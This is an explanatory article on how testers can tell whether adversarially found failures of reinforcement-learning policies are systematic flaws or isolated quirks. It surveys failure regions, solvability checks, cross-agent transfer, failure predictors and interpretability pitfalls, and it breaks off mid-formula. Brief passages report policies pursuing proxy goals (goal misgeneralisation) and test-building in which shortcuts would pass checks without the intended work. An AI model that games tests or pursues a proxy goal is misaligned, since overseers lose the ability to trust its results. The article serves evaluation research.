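# Whether adversarially found failures of capable policies reveal systematic flaws or isolated quirks

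## What is the difference between a systematic flaw and an isolated quirk?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, usually called an agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, often a simulated one, and receives a numerical reward that depends on how well it is doing. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. The result is a policy, a rule that takes in what the agent currently observes and returns an action. In most current systems the rule is stored in a neural network, not written in a form that a person could read and check. Engineers have trained policies that park cars, keep simulated humanoid robots upright and play board games better than any human. They mostly judge a policy by running many trials and averaging the results.

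A policy can do very well on such an average and still fail badly in situations that someone has deliberately searched for. The failure may be one of many caused by something the policy has learned wrongly, or it may depend on incidental details of that situation.

An episode is a single trial, which runs until the agent completes the task, fails or runs out of time. The settings fixed before the agent acts make up the episode's environment configuration. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used three tasks in *DreamTest*, a method for finding failures of trained agents. In their parking task, a configuration is a list of 24 numbers giving the goal slot, the car's starting position and heading, and which slots hold parked cars. For a humanoid robot, it is 47 numbers describing the initial state of the joints, and for a self-driving car, it is the geometry of the road. In a two-player game, the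 opponent takes the place of the configuration. The tester holds one policy, the victim, fixed and trains another, the adversary, to beat it.

The average-case score is the policy's performance averaged over configurations drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Write f(x) for the probability that the policy fails when it starts from configuration x. (This is a probability because both the agent and the simulator may involve chance.) If p(x) is the density with which configurations turn up, then

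overall failure rate = ∫ f(x) p(x) dx,

which is the quantity that Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, set out to estimate. The integral is one number, and very different functions f can give the same one. It is also expensive to measure when failures are rare. Confidence that the failure rate lies below some small ε takes at least 1/ε episodes, and the humanoid agent that Uesato and colleagues describe fell about once in 110,000 episodes, after a training run of 300,000.

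Instead of waiting for a policy to fail by chance, adversarial search chooses configurations or opponents to make it fail. It typically runs some candidates, sees which gave the worst results and uses those to pick the next ones. *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, by Ruderman, Everett and colleagues, applied this method to the layouts of three-dimensional mazes. The agents navigated mazes at a human level on average, yet the search found surprisingly simple mazes in which they failed to reach the goal. The paper suggests that there may be whole directions in which an agent has failed to carry over what it learned in training to new cases. Whether that is right depends on the kind of failure the search has found.

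### Two failures in a car park

A systematic flaw is a wrong general rule in the policy that causes failure across a class of situations one can describe in advance. In the parking task, for example, a policy might be trained only on scenes where at least one slot beside the goal holds a parked car, and learn to line itself up with that car. It would then stop across the markings when both neighbouring slots are empty. A tester who understood one such failure could list many more without running them.

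A parking policy might clip a bumper when it starts from one exact position and heading, because a few small steering errors happen to add up, but park well from every other start nearby, even one a centimetre away. This is an isolated quirk, a failure that depends on incidental details and predicts no other failure.

The words "in advance" matter in the first definition because a proposed rule is informative only if it predicts failures that nobody has seen yet. Once a set of failures is known, anyone can describe it by listing them, and with some ingenuity can usually find a property they share.

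The imagined parking rule is a misgeneralised heuristic, a shortcut that worked in training and that the policy still applies where it no longer works. The flaw behind the cyclic attack, with which weak players can beat superhuman Go programs, is a well-known candidate for this type. Goals can misgeneralise in a similar way. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies policies that act as if they pursued a proxy goal, which calls for much the same behaviour as the intended goal in the training environment but different behaviour elsewhere. Such a policy may be entirely competent in a new environment, but it will fail wherever the two goals require different behaviour, because it acts on the wrong one.

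The difference between a flaw and a quirk can be a matter of degree, because a wrong rule can be narrow or can take hold only some of the time. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) draw much the same distinction for agents built on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Their standard example is an agent that computes a total and then stops without saving the required report. To classify this failure, they run the same agent on new tasks that keep the suspected cause (a result that the agent has to save) but change the subject, the data or the file format. If they run three or more new tasks and the error recurs in at least two thirds of them, they class it as "agent behavior". If it never recurs, they class it as "task-specific", and they class anything in between as "weak".

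Functional-safety standards use the related term "systematic failure" more broadly. IEC 61508, whose wording Electropedia's entry *systematic failure* (2014) reproduces, applies it to any failure "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause" that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or similar factors can eliminate. A fixed network is deterministic, as *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) points out for a network that detects signs in images, so every reproducible failure of a policy, including the clipped bumper, would count as systematic under this definition.

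### Where failures lie and what produces them

Software testers have worked on a version of this problem for decades. *Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes a fault, which is a defect in the code, from a failure, which is a wrong output for some input, and notes that one fault can cause many failures. In a neural network policy, the equivalent of a fault is a wrong rule rather than a faulty line of code.

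There are two separate questions to ask about a policy's failures. The geometric question is whether the configurations on which the policy fails lie close together in the space of all configurations. The causal question is whether one wrong rule produces those failures. People often treat these as the same question, which is somewhat understandable for ordinary numerical software, where the answers tend to agree. Chen, Kuo and colleagues cite a 1993 study of control functions for nuclear reactors, in which Bishop found that virtually every fault caused failures in one contiguous region of the inputs. A connected set of failing inputs like this is called a failure region.

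The usual classification of failure regions by shape comes from Chan and colleagues in 1996. In a block pattern, the failing inputs fill one or a few compact areas. In a strip pattern, they form a long, narrow band. In a point pattern, they are scattered over the whole domain, singly or in tiny patches. Chan and colleagues argued that blocks and strips are much more common than points.

Very small mistakes can produce each shape. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Ackah-Arthur and colleagues, 2019) gives a program that applies a wrong formula whenever its two inputs both lie between 0 and 10, so the failing inputs form a block. *Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Leung and Mak, 2004) illustrates the strip with a program that takes two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 10. The program should check whether x + y is greater than 4 but checks whether it is greater than 3, so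 it fails exactly when 3 < x + y ≤ 4. These inputs form a diagonal band that covers 3.5 percent of the square of possible inputs.

In the point pattern, failures that look isolated can share a single cause. Chen, Ackah-Arthur and colleagues use the example of a program that should add its inputs X and Y when both are multiples of 4, but subtracts them instead. That one wrong minus sign makes it fail on roughly one pair of whole numbers in 16, including (4, 4), (4, 8) and (8, 4). A tester who found the failure at (8, 4) and tried all the neighboring inputs would find nothing wrong with them, and might well dismiss the failure as an accident. But grouping the inputs by their remainders after division by 4 puts every failure in the same cell, (0, 0).

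The same thing can happen with a policy whenever the numbers in the configuration do not express the feature that the policy responds to. In the example of the car that needs a neighbour, whether the goal slot has one depends on both the goal slot and the list of occupied slots, and none of the 24 numbers records it directly. A failure at slot 3 with slots 2 and 4 empty is numerically far from a failure at slot 11 with slots 10 and 12 empty. Yet adding a car in slot 4 changes only one entry and turns the first failure into a success. The failures therefore look scattered in the space of configurations, with successes in between. Sorting the same tests by the number of cars beside the goal puts the failures in a single block at zero.

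The answer to the geometric question depends on how one measures distance. Chen, Kuo and colleagues argue that a useful measure should estimate how likely two inputs are to fail in the same way, and that the best guide is the similarity of the computations they trigger. They imagine an object-recognition program whose behaviour depends only on an object's shape, its base colour (red, blue or green) and whether it is larger than one cubic metre. The distance between a light red sphere and a deep red sphere of the same size is then zero, however different the shades' numerical codes are. Ordinary distance works for many numerical programs because they mostly process neighbouring numbers in the same steps. A tester does not know a neural network's steps, so they have to guess which features matter.

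Conversely, failures may cluster simply because the task is hardest in that area, and a policy can fail at a hard task for several unrelated reasons. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) reports both block-shaped and scattered failures in three classic control tasks, with the blocks in places where the task is difficult. In one of these tasks, the agent must balance a pole on a moving cart, and an episode fails if the pole tips too far or the cart runs out of track. Two neighbouring starting points could therefore lead to failure through different mistakes, and the shape of the failure region would not show the difference.

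For configurations with many values, the shape may be impossible to determine. Lin and colleagues also tested a humanoid with 47 starting values but left it out of their study of shapes. Trying just two settings of each value would take 2⁴⁷ runs, about 140 trillion.

### Two policies with the same score

An artificial example makes the geometric difference exact. Testing researchers often use such examples. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020), for example, describes simulations in which the input domain is a unit square, or its equivalent in more dimensions, and the experimenter places failure regions of a chosen shape and total size inside it.

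Suppose each configuration is a point in a unit square and configurations are drawn uniformly, so the chance of landing in any part of the square equals its area. Suppose also that the policy fails on 1 configuration in 10,000. Experiments have found both higher and lower failure rates. The four policies for which Lin and colleagues report rates failed between 56 and 226 times in 100,000 random tests, while the humanoid agent of Uesato and colleagues failed about once in 100,000.

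In case A, the failures fill one block of 0.01 by 0.01. In case B, they form 1,000 specks spread evenly over the square, each with an area of 0.0000001. If the specks are square, their sides are about 0.0003 long and neighboring specks are about 0.03 apart, 100 times the length of a side. The failing area is 0.0001 in both cases, so both policies succeed 99.99 percent of the time, and a tester who samples at random will need 10,000 trials on average to see a first failure.

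The two cases differ in how configurations near a failure behave. If we pick a failing configuration at random and move it by 0.001 in a random direction, the new configuration in case A also fails about 88% of the time, because the move leaves the block only if the starting point was near an edge. In case B the new configuration never fails, because the move is longer than a speck is wide but much too short to reach the next speck.

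None of this establishes what caused the failures. A single wrong rule would naturally explain the block in case A, but two or three different mistakes in the same difficult corner could produce it equally well. The specks in case B may be 1,000 separate accidents of training, or they may share one cause. Suppose they sit on a regular grid of 25 columns and 40 rows. A policy that fails whenever the horizontal coordinate is just past a multiple of 0.04 and the vertical coordinate is just past a multiple of 0.025 would produce all of them, and a tester who worked out this rule from a handful of specks could predict the rest. Until someone works it out, the tester's results look the same as they would with 1,000 accidents. "Quirk" is therefore the more provisional of the two verdicts, because someone could always discover a relevant feature that nobody had thought to measure.

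## How can a tester tell which kind of failure has been found?

Suppose an adversarial search has found one configuration on which an otherwise good policy fails. The tester can then try nearby configurations, run the same configuration on other agents, try to state a rule that explains the failure, check whether that rule predicts new failures, retrain the policy and see whether the repair carries over to unseen variants, or look for a cause inside the network. Each of these tests can mislead, and several do if the task was impossible to begin with.

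### Was the task possible?

A search for failures will also find tasks that no agent could complete, such as a maze with no path to the goal. Most small changes to the maze leave it impossible, and a tester can easily state a rule that predicts more failures. These failures look systematic but provide no information about the policy. *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (2023) calls failures that come from invalid or unrealistic inputs "spurious" and infers readable rules that predict them. An accurate rule may therefore describe a problem with the test inputs rather than a flaw in the policy.

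*Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) presents AIProbe, a tool that gives each task to both the agent and a planner. It works in three steps.

1. AIProbe generates the tests. A person lists the settings that can vary and the values each may take. AIProbe divides the range of every setting into equal intervals and draws values from each interval (a method called Latin hypercube sampling), so that the tests spread over the whole range. It picks environments in this way, and then start and goal states within each environment.
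2. The planner tries to solve each task. It has the same actions as the agent but makes no use of the agent's policy or reward. It estimates how many actions separate the start from the goal, tries random sequences of that length in the simulator, and continues from wherever they end. If it hits a forbidden state, such as a crash, it steps back and tries another route. If it finds no plan, a breadth-first search, which tries shorter sequences of actions before longer ones, checks whether the task really is impossible.
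3. The agent attempts the tasks. If it fails where the planner succeeded, AIProbe records an agent error. If the planner found no plan, AIProbe records an environment error.

Mehta and colleagues tried this in five domains. The table gives averages over ten runs of 10,000 tasks each, for agents without planted defects.

| Domain | What the agent must do | Planner found a plan | Judged impossible | Agent failed although a plan existed |
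|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Steer an aircraft clear of another | 9,975 | 25 | 263 |
| Cooperative Navigation | Bring three agents to three landmarks without collisions | 9,939 | 48 | 98 |
| Flappy Bird | Fly through gaps between pipes | 1,375 | 933 | 268 |
| Lava | Cross a grid without touching lava | 3,185 | 6,815 | 0 |
| Bipedal Walker | Walk over rough ground on two legs | no result | no result | no result |

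The check matters because in Lava every task the agent failed, about two thirds of the total, was impossible. In Bipedal Walker the agent failed about 7,900 of 10,000 tasks, but nobody knows how many of these failures were its fault, because the physics engine is not fully deterministic and the planner cannot handle that. In Flappy Bird the planner ran out of time on about 7,700 tasks. The ACAS Xu count is uncertain because elsewhere the paper gives the average number of failures for the unmodified agent as both 54 and 483.

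Mehta and colleagues also planted defects by hiding part of what the agent observes, weakening its reward, or both. In Cooperative Navigation, this raised the number of agent errors from 98 to between about 3,400 and 9,000. But a worse agent can evidently fail fewer tests, since in ACAS Xu the number fell to 125 or fewer. They attribute the drop to the defective agents flying faster and so avoiding collisions.

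A plan proves that a task is possible, but a planner that finds no plan may just have searched badly. With a limit of 30 minutes per task, AIProbe's search classed 817 Flappy Bird tasks as impossible, while a plain breadth-first search could establish this for only 20. Even a plan does not prove that the test was fair, because the planner can crash, go back and try again, while the policy gets one attempt and may not observe everything it needs.

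AIProbe also does not distinguish systematic flaws from isolated quirks. It records any failure on a solvable task as an agent error, and the paper calls all such errors "systemic".

Some methods don't need a planner. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) describes one from Eniser and colleagues, who make a task easier and run the policy again. If the policy solves the original task but fails the easier one, its failure on the easier one was avoidable.

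### Trying nearby configurations

Once the tester knows the task was possible, the easiest test is to change the configuration slightly and run the policy again. If the policy also fails in most of these similar configurations, the failure does not depend on one exact combination of values. But as the previous section explained, failures in similar configurations can have different causes, and a single cause can produce scattered failures.

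It helps to keep the suspected cause and change everything else. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) distinguishes between distorting the pixels of a game's image and changing the game's state while preserving the relevant concept, for example by mirroring the scene. For the parking policy that needs a neighbouring car, a tester could mirror the whole car park, or move the goal to another slot with empty slots on both sides. If the policy still fails, the slot's number and position were probably incidental.

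The tester should sample these neighbours afresh, because the search method itself can cause the failures it has already collected to cluster. Many methods slightly alter a promising configuration and keep the result if it scores well on the search's own measure. They therefore collect many failures around their first few finds, even if the policy's failures are spread evenly. Mehta and colleagues ran MDPFuzz, a tool that works this way, on ACAS Xu. It found 183 failures on average, but only 9 distinct ones. The list of 183 mainly reflects where the tool searched, but a tester who saw only that list might take it as evidence that the policy had a few large failure regions.

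A search can be narrow even if it doesn't use mutation. When Mehta and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4o for ACAS Xu tasks that the agent would probably fail, about half of its 10,000 suggestions produced failures. But those suggestions covered only about an eightieth as much of the state space as AIProbe's tests.

Whether failures appear clustered also depends on what the tester measures. Mazouni and colleagues tested a policy that lands a simulated spacecraft, using searches that look for varied behaviour. These searches found more varied failures than random testing did when failures were compared by where and how fast the craft first touched the ground. When failures were compared by how the episodes ended, those found by the searches were up to 30% closer together than those found by random testing. The researchers interpret this as the craft touching down in many different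 places and then hitting the same edge of the landscape.

In games, an adversary is rewarded for winning, so once it can reliably beat the victim one way, further training does little to push it toward others. A thousand wins by the same trick therefore amount to one finding, and they don't show whether the victim has other weaknesses. To find out, a tester has to block the trick or train new adversaries from scratch, then check whether they win in other ways.

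### Running the failure on other agents

If separately trained agents fail on the same configuration, the failure is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) measured how often failures transfer between policies in simplified versions of four Atari games. They trained more than 100 policies per game with the same algorithm, searched for configurations where a single policy failed, and tested 20 other strong policies on them. A policy failed if its game ended within ten steps. On average, about 24% of the other policies also failed in Breakout, 42% in Asterix, 50% in Seaquest and 88% in Space Invaders.

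Space Invaders looks like the clearest case of a shared flaw, but it is also the game with the fewest tests shown to be fair. The policies used as a check passed only 38% of the cases between them. Betten and colleagues suspect that many of the remaining cases were impossible, and their method keeps only tests that at least one policy passes. This filter is sensible, but if every policy has learned the same wrong rule, it discards the failures that would reveal that rule. Using a planner as the check avoids this problem because a planner has not been through the same training.

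Shared training can also make failures transfer between policies. If no parking policy ever saw a goal slot with empty slots on both sides, all the policies might learn to rely on a neighbouring car. That would be a real systematic flaw, but a policy with different training data might not have it. The policies might instead learn nothing about such scenes and each fail in its own way. Huang and colleagues found a sign that common origins matter among agents built on language models. Of nine pairs of agents that differed only in the version of the model or in the software around it, four shared at least one type of failure, compared with 26 of 181 other pairs.

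So it helps to check how the agents fail as well as whether they fail. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) tested three models that take both images and text on mazes whose difficulty an exact solver could calculate. The models solved only 6 of 150 episodes, so a simple transfer test would show almost perfect agreement between them. But each model tended to end its failed episodes in a different way.

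A failure that does not transfer to other policies may still be systematic. A policy can learn a wrong rule that policies from other training runs do not learn, and it will apply that rule wherever it fits.

### Stating a rule

People are good at finding explanations, even for things that have none. This can mislead testers, who tend to treat a failure as stronger evidence of a flaw when they can explain it and reproduce it at will.

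Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this with an image-recognition model. They showed 15 participants groups of 20 images, most of them chosen by algorithms that look for related errors, and asked them to describe the kind of image the model did badly on. They then collected other images that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its average for that type of object. Of the 136 descriptions they could check, 70 were correct.

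Descriptions that fitted more of the images were no more likely to be correct. Among those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions based on the algorithms' groups. The three people who saw the same group all gave equivalent descriptions only a quarter of the time. Even when a group was a random sample of the model's errors, participants wrote descriptions that fitted almost nine of the 20 images on average.

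Researchers can make this mistake too. Atrey and colleagues reviewed claims about game-playing agents that were based on saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's choices. They found 46 such claims in 11 papers, and only three of the claims came with further or more direct experimental evidence. A popular claim was that agents playing Breakout learn to aim the ball at a tunnel through the bricks. The heatmap highlighted the area around the tunnel, but when Atrey and colleagues mirrored the bricks, the ball and the paddle, the highlighting did not move with the tunnel.

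Publication probably makes this worse, because failures with neat explanations make good examples for papers and unexplained ones tend to go unpublished. Readers who know only the published examples will then overestimate how many failures have a simple cause.

*Beyond Value*, a paper by Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues from the 2022 planning conference ICAPS, considers testers with relevant expertise and better tools. The agent they test plays a strategy game called Tug-of-War, in which each player buys buildings that produce troops to attack the other player's bases. The agent chooses its purchases by predicting how the game will continue. A tester writes rules that these predictions should obey, such as "a base's health never increases", and the software lists every violation.

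Seven graduate students who had taken a reinforcement learning course wrote 126 rules after a half-hour tutorial. Of these, 98 followed from the rules of the game, 12 described things that are usually true, and 16 were wrong. Most of the usable rules were original, though about 30 drew on examples of flaws the researchers provided. So the students were good at describing correct reasoning, but the study did not measure whether they could tell from one violation how far the underlying flaw extended.

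A case study by the agent's developers in the same paper addresses that question more directly. They noticed that the agent predicted troops called immortals when it had no building that could produce them. This flaw was much narrower than a general failure to learn that troops need buildings. In the one game they examined, the developers found 663 such errors for immortals but only two for banelings, another type of troop. Base health showed a similar gap. The agent wrongly predicted an increase for the enemy's top base in 26,540 of 103,520 transitions, but for its own top base in only 2,403. Both flaws covered many situations, but a single example of either would have made it look broader than it was. The developers suspect that the agent had too little experience with immortals, which it rarely bought.

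### Predicting new failures

The best way to check an explanation made up after the fact is to use it to predict new failures. The tester writes the explanation down as a rule, then generates new configurations that the rule covers and similar ones that it does not. If the policy fails much more often on the first group, the rule describes a real pattern in the policy's failures. This is the most informative of the six tests because it checks directly for what defines a systematic flaw.

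The number of new tests needed depends on how often the policy fails anyway. If it fails on 1 configuration in 1,000, the chance that it fails three independent new tests in a row is about one in a billion (0.001³). If it fails on 60% of configurations, that chance is more than a fifth (0.6³ = 0.216), so the tester needs many more tests or has to check that the same mistake recurs.

Huang and colleagues made that second check on 119 explanations of individual failures. They ran fewer than three new tasks for 25 of them. Of the other 94, 48 never recurred, 26 recurred occasionally, and 20 met the standard for a general behaviour of the agent. The standard was fairly lenient, since an error counted as recurring in a task if it appeared in any one of several attempts. The results concern language-model agents and may not carry over to control policies, but they suggest that a plausible explanation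 of a single failure often doesn't generalise.

A failed prediction can also mislead. The rule may be slightly wrong, as "troops need buildings" was, and a narrower version might predict very well. The new tests can also be faulty. In 565 of 1,451 rounds of test-building, Huang and colleagues' reviewing software found a shortcut that would have passed the test without the intended work. In 255 rounds, the automatic checker imposed a requirement that was not in the instructions.

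### Repairing the policy and looking inside it

A tester can also train the policy further on the failure and then try variants that the new training left out. For example, the tester could train the parking policy on slot 3 with both neighbouring slots empty, then test it on slot 11 with both neighbouring slots empty. If the policy now parks correctly in slot 11, the two failures probably had something in common.

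But further training might have made the policy better at parking in general. To rule this out, the tester should give a second copy of the policy the same amount of training on random configurations and compare the two. If the repair does not carry over, the result is harder to interpret, because the failures may be unrelated, or the policy may have learned an exception for slot 3 and kept the wrong rule everywhere else.

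The remaining test is to look for the cause in the network itself. If a tester could find a component that responds to neighbouring cars, and changing it removed the failures at every slot without affecting the rest of the policy's behaviour, that would be strong evidence for a single cause.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains why such findings need care. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Using standard analysis, they found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Methods for interpreting neural networks can produce similarly misleading results. In the paper's demonstration, a simple classifier could tell positive from negative film reviews with some success by reading the internal activity of a language network with random weights, which had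 learned nothing. Similarly, a tester might be able to tell from a parking policy's internal activity that a neighbouring car is present, even if the policy never uses that information.

Changing a component and observing the effect gives better evidence, but networks often have several pathways that can produce the same behaviour. Switching off a component in one pathway may have no effect because another pathway takes over, and a tester could wrongly conclude that the component played no part. For the same reason, several incompatible explanations can fit a network equally well. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights, to see whether the supposed cause appears there too. This exposes some false discoveries, but it cannot show which of two explanations is right if both fit the trained network.

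## Do failures of control policies cluster, and can they be predicted?

Simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole or keeping a car on a road, are good for finding patterns in failures because a computer can run them hundreds of thousands of times. Some also have so few starting values that a tester can plot every failure on a page. If a policy fails because of a few wrong rules, its failures should cluster on the plot, or at least share features that let someone predict new ones. Researchers have tried both looking for clusters and predicting failures.

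### Where the failures lie

Lin and colleagues wanted agents that almost never fail. For each of four tasks, they trained agents and ran 100,000 random tests on each until they found an agent that failed at least once but fewer than 500 times. They then compared random testing with their own method, which first tries the settings a person would expect to be hardest and then spreads its tests evenly over the gaps. The last two columns give the average number of tests before the first failure, over 20 repetitions.

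| Task | Starting values | Settings expected to be hardest | Failures in 100,000 random tests | Random testing | Hardest settings first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole (balance a pole on a cart) | 4 | Extremes of every range | 226 | 492 | 63 |
| Lunar Lander (land a spacecraft on a pad) | 2 | Extremes of every range | 164 | 533 | 70 |
| Mountain Car (drive out of a valley) | 2 | Bottom of the valley, at rest | 56 | 2,177 | 444 |
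| Humanoid (walk without falling) | 47 | Extremes of every range | 112 | 1,261 | 525 |

The difficulty guesses were based only on each task's description, without knowledge of the policy. They still cut the number of tests by 58% to 87%, so a tester can predict roughly where many of these failures lie before running any tests.

To see the shapes of the failure regions, Lin and colleagues trained three agents on each of the three smaller tasks, using eight training algorithms in all. They ran up to 100,000 tests on each agent and plotted the results. Block-shaped groups of failures appeared in the regions they had expected to be hard, and agents trained on the same task with different algorithms had such blocks. They also found scattered failures elsewhere, which they had not predicted.

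The researchers judged these shapes by eye, so it's unclear what share of the failures falls within the blocks. Each Cart Pole plot shows only two of the four starting values, so two failures that look close together may differ widely in the other two.

Some search methods would have shown far fewer failures or missed a whole group of them. G-Model, which trains a generative model to propose tests, tends to propose extreme settings, while the Mountain Car failures lie nearer the middle. In 20 attempts of up to 100,000 tests each, it found a Mountain Car failure only once. Another method, QD, concentrates on altering failures it has already found. It found many failures in Cart Pole but missed a group in which the cart starts almost motionless near the left end of its range. Lin and colleagues think more tests would not have helped much.

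Nobody could draw such a map for the Humanoid, which has too many starting values, as the first section explained. A block of failures would also be hard to recognise in so many dimensions. If all the Humanoid agent's failures, about 0.11% of the space, formed a single cube, each side would cover 87% of the range of its value, because 0.87 multiplied by itself 47 times is roughly 0.001. On a plot of any two values, the failures would cover most of the area.

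Lin and colleagues plot Humanoid failures against the pair of values, out of 1,081 possible pairs, that showed the most clustering. The failures gather in two opposite corners of the plot, but with that many pairs to choose from, some would look clustered by chance.

### Difficulty or a wrong rule?

The failures do cluster in blocks, but the blocks may only show where the task is hardest. Lin and colleagues trained other agents that succeed on all the failing configurations in the three smaller tasks, and concluded that the failures come from the original agent's wrong actions. This shows that those configurations can be solved, but the original policy could still be slightly imperfect everywhere and fail only where there is no room for error.

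In Mountain Car, for example, the car has to build up momentum before it can climb out of the valley, and it fails if it takes more than 200 steps. Suppose that a perfect driver would need 190 steps from the hardest starts and 120 from the easiest, and that a policy wastes 15 steps wherever it starts. The policy will fail only in a block around the hardest starts, although it drives no worse there. A tester could predict new failures very well, but the policy would not be following a wrong rule that applied only inside the block.

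The results for the actual Mountain Car agent fit this explanation fairly well. Its score is the negative of the number of steps it took, and the failures are surrounded by low-scoring starts, from which the agent succeeds slowly. Cart Pole has no such warning zone, since every successful test scores exactly 500.

Better evidence for a flaw in the policy would be failures at easy settings, or failures at some hard settings but not at others that are equally hard. The Cart Pole results hint at the second pattern. The task is symmetrical, with the same starting ranges, track limits and pushing force on both sides, so every start on the left is exactly as hard as its mirror image on the right. Yet the main Cart Pole agent's failures are on the left. Difficulty may explain why they are near an edge, but not why they are near only one, so the policy must handle the two sides differently. Lin and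 colleagues report where these failures lie but do not draw this conclusion.

Agents that share a task also share its difficult settings, which weakens the similarity between algorithms as evidence of a flaw. Lin and colleagues conclude that the pattern depends largely on the environment and not on the agent. A tester can use the pattern to look for failures but can infer little from it about what any one agent has learned.

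The scattered failures may reveal more about the individual policies, since they do not occur where the task is expected to be hardest. Nobody has checked whether these failures share a feature. Every test also used the same random seed, so some of the failures might disappear with a different one.

The same problem arises with real robots. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (Yu and Qiu, 2026) tested four policies on a cheap tabletop robot arm. Three were vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. All four policies learned the tasks from human demonstrations. Each policy attempted each of four tasks 20 times, for 320 trials in total, with no adversarial search.

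Yu and Qiu sorted the failures into four types: unstable grasps, repeated movements that achieve nothing, carrying on as if a failed step had succeeded, and missing a precise target. Unstable execution, which covers the first two types, was the main source of failure for every policy. This pattern may not reflect a systematic flaw in the policies, because all four controlled the same arm, whose imprecise motors, loose joints and delayed responses could well make objects slip regardless of what a policy has learned. With only four types, some type was also bound to recur. The study describes how ordinary failures happen, and its results may not carry over to the rare failures of policies that almost always succeed.

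### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

A map is useful only when there are few starting values. A failure predictor, which estimates the policy's chance of failing from the configuration alone, can handle many more. But a predictor learns from examples of failure, and a good agent rarely fails. Collecting even three failures of their humanoid agent would have taken Uesato and colleagues about as many episodes as training it did.

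Uesato and colleagues solved this by using failures from earlier in training, when the agent was worse. These were already in the training records, so they required no extra data collection. They left out the beginning of training, when the agent fails very often, and trained a predictor on the rest. The predictor takes a configuration x and a description θ of the agent version, which records how far training had progressed and how much random noise was added to the agent's actions. It estimates f(x, θ), the probability that this version fails in this configuration.

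A toy example in the paper shows why this can work. Suppose the failure probability is the product of two parts,

f(x, θ) = g(x) h(θ),

where g(x) describes how dangerous the configuration is and h(θ) how prone to failure that version of the agent is. If an early version fails 1,000 times as often as the final one, the same number of episodes yields 1,000 times as many failures, and the predictor can learn g 1,000 times faster. It will still have a poor estimate of h for the final agent. But this doesn't matter for finding failures, because multiplying every prediction by the same number leaves their order unchanged.

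Real failures do not split so neatly. The predictor is a neural network, so with enough data it can also learn that some configurations are dangerous only for certain versions of the agent. But if the final agent fails in ways that the weaker versions never did, data from those versions will not help predict those failures. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the weaker versions failing in similar ways to the final agent.

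The tests covered two tasks. In the driving task, 12 numbers define the shape of a race track, and the agent fails if it hits a wall. In the humanoid task, a simulated body starts in one of 60 million poses, and the agent fails if the body falls. To search for a failure, the tester draws 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses at random, runs the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk of failure, and repeats this until the agent fails.

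| Median of five agents | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to first failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to first failure, with predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Saving (range over the five agents) | 198-fold (65 to 250) | 3,100-fold (2,100 to 3,800) |
| Time to first failure, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time to first failure, with predictor | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |

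The times with the predictor leave out its training, which took 5 minutes for driving and 70 minutes for the humanoid.

### What a working predictor shows

These savings are evidence that not every failure is an isolated quirk. The policy failed on about one in 33 of the poses that the predictor picked, compared with one in 110,000 overall. The predictor had almost certainly never seen those poses, since there were 60 million to draw from. If every failure were isolated, past failures would carry no information about new poses, and the policy would fail no more often on the predictor's picks than on any others.

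When Uesato and colleagues drew ten times as many candidates before picking the one ranked most dangerous, they found failures about 1.7 times faster in driving and 2.4 times faster with the humanoid. The ranking was therefore informative even among the highest-ranked candidates.

They also tried rerunning the configurations that had caused failures in training. For one of the five humanoid agents, this found no failures. The agent had learned to cope with all those poses, but it still fell from others, which the predictor could find. Training seems to have fixed the individual cases but not whatever they had in common.

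Difficulty may again be what they had in common. Uesato and colleagues describe g(x) as the underlying structure of difficult states, and a predictor trained on weaker versions of an agent will learn what makes a configuration hard for weak and strong agents alike. One could test this by using the predictor on a separately trained agent that performs equally well. The predictor would mostly be measuring the task's difficulty if it worked just as well there, but would have learned something specific to the original agent if it worked much less well.

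Uesato and colleagues trained their driving agents on tracks with sharper turns than those in the tests, because this made failures roughly 20 times rarer. This one simple change evidently affected most of the failures, which would be surprising if they were unrelated. Before the change, the agents may have had a wrong rule for turns, such as entering them too fast, or too little practice at difficult driving of any kind. The paper doesn't compare sharper turns with other ways of making the tracks harder, so it's unclear which explanation is right.

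The 198-fold saving was measured on agents that had already received this training. So the failures that remained were still predictable.

### Does the predictor cover every kind of failure?

A search can stop at the first failure, so it may keep finding the same kind. Estimating the overall failure rate is a stricter test because the tester needs a sample that represents all the failures. Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling for this. The tester deliberately chooses dangerous configurations more often than they would naturally occur, then gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate. If p(x) is the natural density of configurations, as before, and q(x) is the density from which the tester draws, then

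estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ Cᵢ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

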